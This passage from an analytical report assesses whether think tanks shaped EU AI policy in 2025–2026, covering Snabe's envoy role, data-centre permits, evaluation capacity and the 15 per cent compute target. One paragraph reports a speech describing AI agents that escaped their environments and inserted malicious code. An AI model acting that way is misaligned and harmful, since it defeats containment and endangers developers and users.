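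| Special zones with faster data-centre permits | 2025 | "Acceleration zones" in the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act | 3 June 2026 | Weak to moderate: right order, several possible sources |
| Government experts who can handle frontier AI | April 2026 | Plan for a European capacity to evaluate models for cyber risks in 2027 | July 2026 | Weak: Mythos explains it better |
| Cooperation on AI with countries such as the UK | April 2026 | Promise of joint work on evaluation with Canada and the UK | 16 September 2026 | Weak: a common idea with diplomatic motives |
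| CERN for AI | September 2024 | RAISE | November 2025 | Weak: von der Leyen had the idea first |

**The AGI report.** The Commission appointed Snabe on 3 June 2026, less than six months after Negele and colleagues called for an AGI Preparedness Report. His role resembles their proposal in that a prominent outsider advises the Commission President. He also delivered his first results in just under six months, the time they had suggested, but that timing was accidental. According to IO+'s *Europe must accelerate to catch up in AI* (2026), the Commission had planned the report for March 2027 and brought it forward because AI advanced faster than expected.

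The mandate is also much narrower. The European Commission's *Commission appoints Jim Hagemann Snabe as Special Envoy for Industrial Artificial Intelligence* calls for a report on industrial AI, including data centres and chips, but not on how governments should cope with sudden job losses or loss of control. The proposed AGI report would have answered three questions, on prosperity, preparation and international stability, and Snabe's mandate mostly covers the first. The Dublin agenda came closer to covering all three, but it only set out a day of discussion. Accounts of the autumn's speeches and meetings do not mention anyone ordering an AGI report. The Commission seems to have used the same format as it did with Draghi, but for a different purpose.

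**Faster permits.** The European Council on Foreign Relations proposed special AI zones in 2025, and CFG made a similar case in a submission. The Commission's acceleration zones could have drawn on either. But officials already had a model in the "acceleration areas" the EU created for renewable energy in 2023, and data-centre companies also wanted faster permits. Europe 2031 can't have influenced this part of the proposal, because it came out eight days after the Commission's package. In September von der Leyen promised more proposals on permits, but for business in general.

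In July 2026 the Commission promised that Europe would be able to evaluate advanced models for cyber risks by 2027. In April, CFG had recommended hiring AI experts, and others had long complained that the AI Office was short of them. But the Commission had already offered contracts for AI safety tests in 2025, and by July it had spent months trying to get access to Mythos. That experience alone could explain why it wanted better ways to test models. The Transformative AI Strategy came out in September, too late to have influenced the promise.

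According to CFG's press release of October 2025, Commission Vice-President Virkkunen described the strategy that created RAISE as a step towards a "CERN for AI". CFG's objections to the strategy suggest that it kept little of CFG's own design for the laboratory.

### Where did the 15 per cent come from?

The compute target is the most promising case of influence because it involves a specific number. In June 2026, Europe 2031 proposed a 15 per cent share of compute by 2031, because this would triple Europe's current 5 per cent share and move it towards a share roughly equal to its 25 per cent of the world economy. The Transformative AI Strategy, published on 14 September, brought the date forward to 2030. Eleven weeks later, Snabe proposed 15 per cent by 2030.

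It is therefore quite possible that Snabe's team took the target from the strategy, whose contributors included people any special envoy would listen to. Someone from the team could also have asked for one of the briefings offered on the strategy's website. But there is no public record of such a briefing, and press accounts of the blueprint do not give a source for the target.

Both groups could also have reached 15 per cent by tripling the starting share of 5 per cent. In 2025 the Commission had already promised to triple Europe's data-centre capacity, and they could have applied that multiple to the share instead. The 5 per cent figure was equally well known. RAND Europe had used almost the same figure in 2025, and Bruegel estimated the EU's share at about 5 per cent in 2026, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *Tomorrow's market today* (2026). The date is not very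 distinctive either, because the EU sets many of its targets for 2030.

The strength of the match as evidence depends on how likely a team working independently was to choose 15 per cent. Suppose an observer who had not yet seen the number thought there was a one-in-four chance that Snabe's team had taken its target from the think tanks. If an independent team would choose 15 per cent a quarter of the time, the match raises that chance to 57 per cent. If an independent team would choose it half of the time, the chance rises only to 40 per cent. These inputs are guesses, but they show why 15 per cent is weaker evidence than a figure an independent team would be less likely to choose, such as 13.5 per cent.

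It is harder to explain by coincidence why the strategy and the blueprint both use a share of the world total, as RAND had advised, when the Commission's own target concerned Europe's capacity. OpenAI had also suggested a capacity target. Its EU economic blueprint asked for an increase of at least 300 per cent by 2030, or at least four times the original amount. Quadrupling the 2.3 gigawatts in Europe 2031's forecast would give Europe only about 3 per cent of world AI compute in 2030, so OpenAI's proposal is an unlikely source for Snabe's figure. Dada and her co-authors did use a share, but it was 20 per cent within five years.

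Even if Snabe's target of a 15 per cent share of AI compute came from the think tanks, it has not yet changed what the Commission plans to build. The June package aims for 65 gigawatts of data centres within a decade, according to The National's *'Making our own choices'* (2026). But the Commission expects only about 28 gigawatts by 2030, well below the roughly 45 that Europe 2031 forecasts the target would require. The Commission would therefore have to rewrite the June plan to meet the target. If it endorses the target in March without doing so, little will change beyond its stated goal.

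The closest Europe 2031 came to a new idea was to offer American companies sites in return for guaranteed access to their models. The blueprint has no clear counterpart to this proposal. Snabe expects private investors to pay for much of the computing, with public support to reduce their long-term risks. When von der Leyen received his report, she called access to the most advanced models "a question of geopolitical power" and warned that others could decide what Europe gets, according to Yeni Şafak's *Von der Leyen urges Europe to accelerate AI adoption and tech sovereignty*. But she concluded that Europe should strengthen its own models, cloud services, energy and chips, and did not propose an access deal with Washington.

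### Citations and national strategies

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) says that "official EU strategies" have cited its research, but its annual report identifies only one citation, on AI and jobs, in the Commission's 2025 Strategic Foresight Report. CFG had answered the consultation for that report, so its submission could plausibly have led to the citation. The citation is good evidence that Commission staff knew CFG's work and thought it worth using. But a foresight report describes long-term trends and doesn't commit money or propose a law, and effects on jobs are a small part of what CFG wanted the EU to prepare for.

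A citation is stronger evidence of influence when it supports a specific decision. The Foresight Report does not link the research to a decision, as an impact assessment would if it used CFG's estimate of permit times to justify a deadline in the Cloud and AI Development Act.

The national claims are potentially stronger. *Europe 2031* says that members of the group behind it co-authored national AI strategies for Germany and the Netherlands and helped shape European AI legislation. If a government adopted a strategy that one of them helped write, that would be much more direct influence than only briefing a minister.

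But a strategy written for a country is not necessarily its government's strategy. For example, experts acting in a personal capacity wrote *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe*, and no government or EU institution commissioned it. Europe 2031 does not name the two national documents or give their status. Stan van Baarsen's work on the Dutch National AI Plan accounts for the Dutch half of the claim, but writing a plan does not show that ministers carried out any of it. Showing influence on policy would require a government decision that followed the plan, such as a new budget line or a changed position in the Council.

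The scenario got attention. AIDAQ called it "viral" and said that people in Europe's capitals had debated it intensely, but it said this in an advertisement for a workshop with one of the scenario's authors. Kaltheuner reports that discussion in closed meetings had shifted towards building European frontier models. Her account is more valuable because she opposes the plan and has no reason to flatter its authors.

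### The other explanations

Kaltheuner dates that change to the months since June, which makes its cause almost impossible to identify. Europe 2031 appeared on 11 June, and the US government issued an order restricting Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the next day. Officials who began to worry about access that month may have been reacting to the scenario, the order or both. The order was probably the bigger shock, because it was real and affected European customers. The scenario had just described the United States rationing Europe's access to AI, so it may have helped officials interpret the order.

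Mythos had begun to influence European leaders before either of them. Europe 2031 itself said in June that the Mythos announcement was making these leaders "slowly" realise how fast AI was advancing. Mythos also gave the Commission practical problems, such as how to test a restricted model and who should be allowed to use it. The July plan on cybersecurity and AI deals with these problems, and everything in it can be explained without think tank influence.

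The attack on Hugging Face in July best explains the tone of von der Leyen's September speech. She referred to AI agents that had escaped their environments and inserted malicious code, and to developers' concerns after the incident. Think tanks had warned about loss of control for years without getting a comparable passage into a State of the Union speech. Their work may still have helped officials recognise the problem sooner, but such influence is hard to trace.

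Companies had better access than the think tanks and in some cases clearer results. Examples include Amodei's phrase, Mensch's invitation to Dublin and the AI omnibus, which postponed the rules for high-risk uses. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, told Soares and Jahangir that the Commission had "teamed up with the tech industry" to deregulate. That is an opponent's description, but many companies had asked for a delay. On data centres, companies and the think tanks around Arq want many of the same things, so we cannot tell from faster permits which of them persuaded the Commission.

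National governments had their own reasons to act. They asked for common rules on sovereign cloud services in December 2025, before most of the think tanks' recent reports came out, and their leaders put investment in new technology on the agenda in March 2026. A think tank might have influenced one of those governments first, in which case its proposal would have reached Brussels as a national position without the think tank's name on it. Outsiders are least likely to notice influence through national governments, because no common register covers meetings with national officials.
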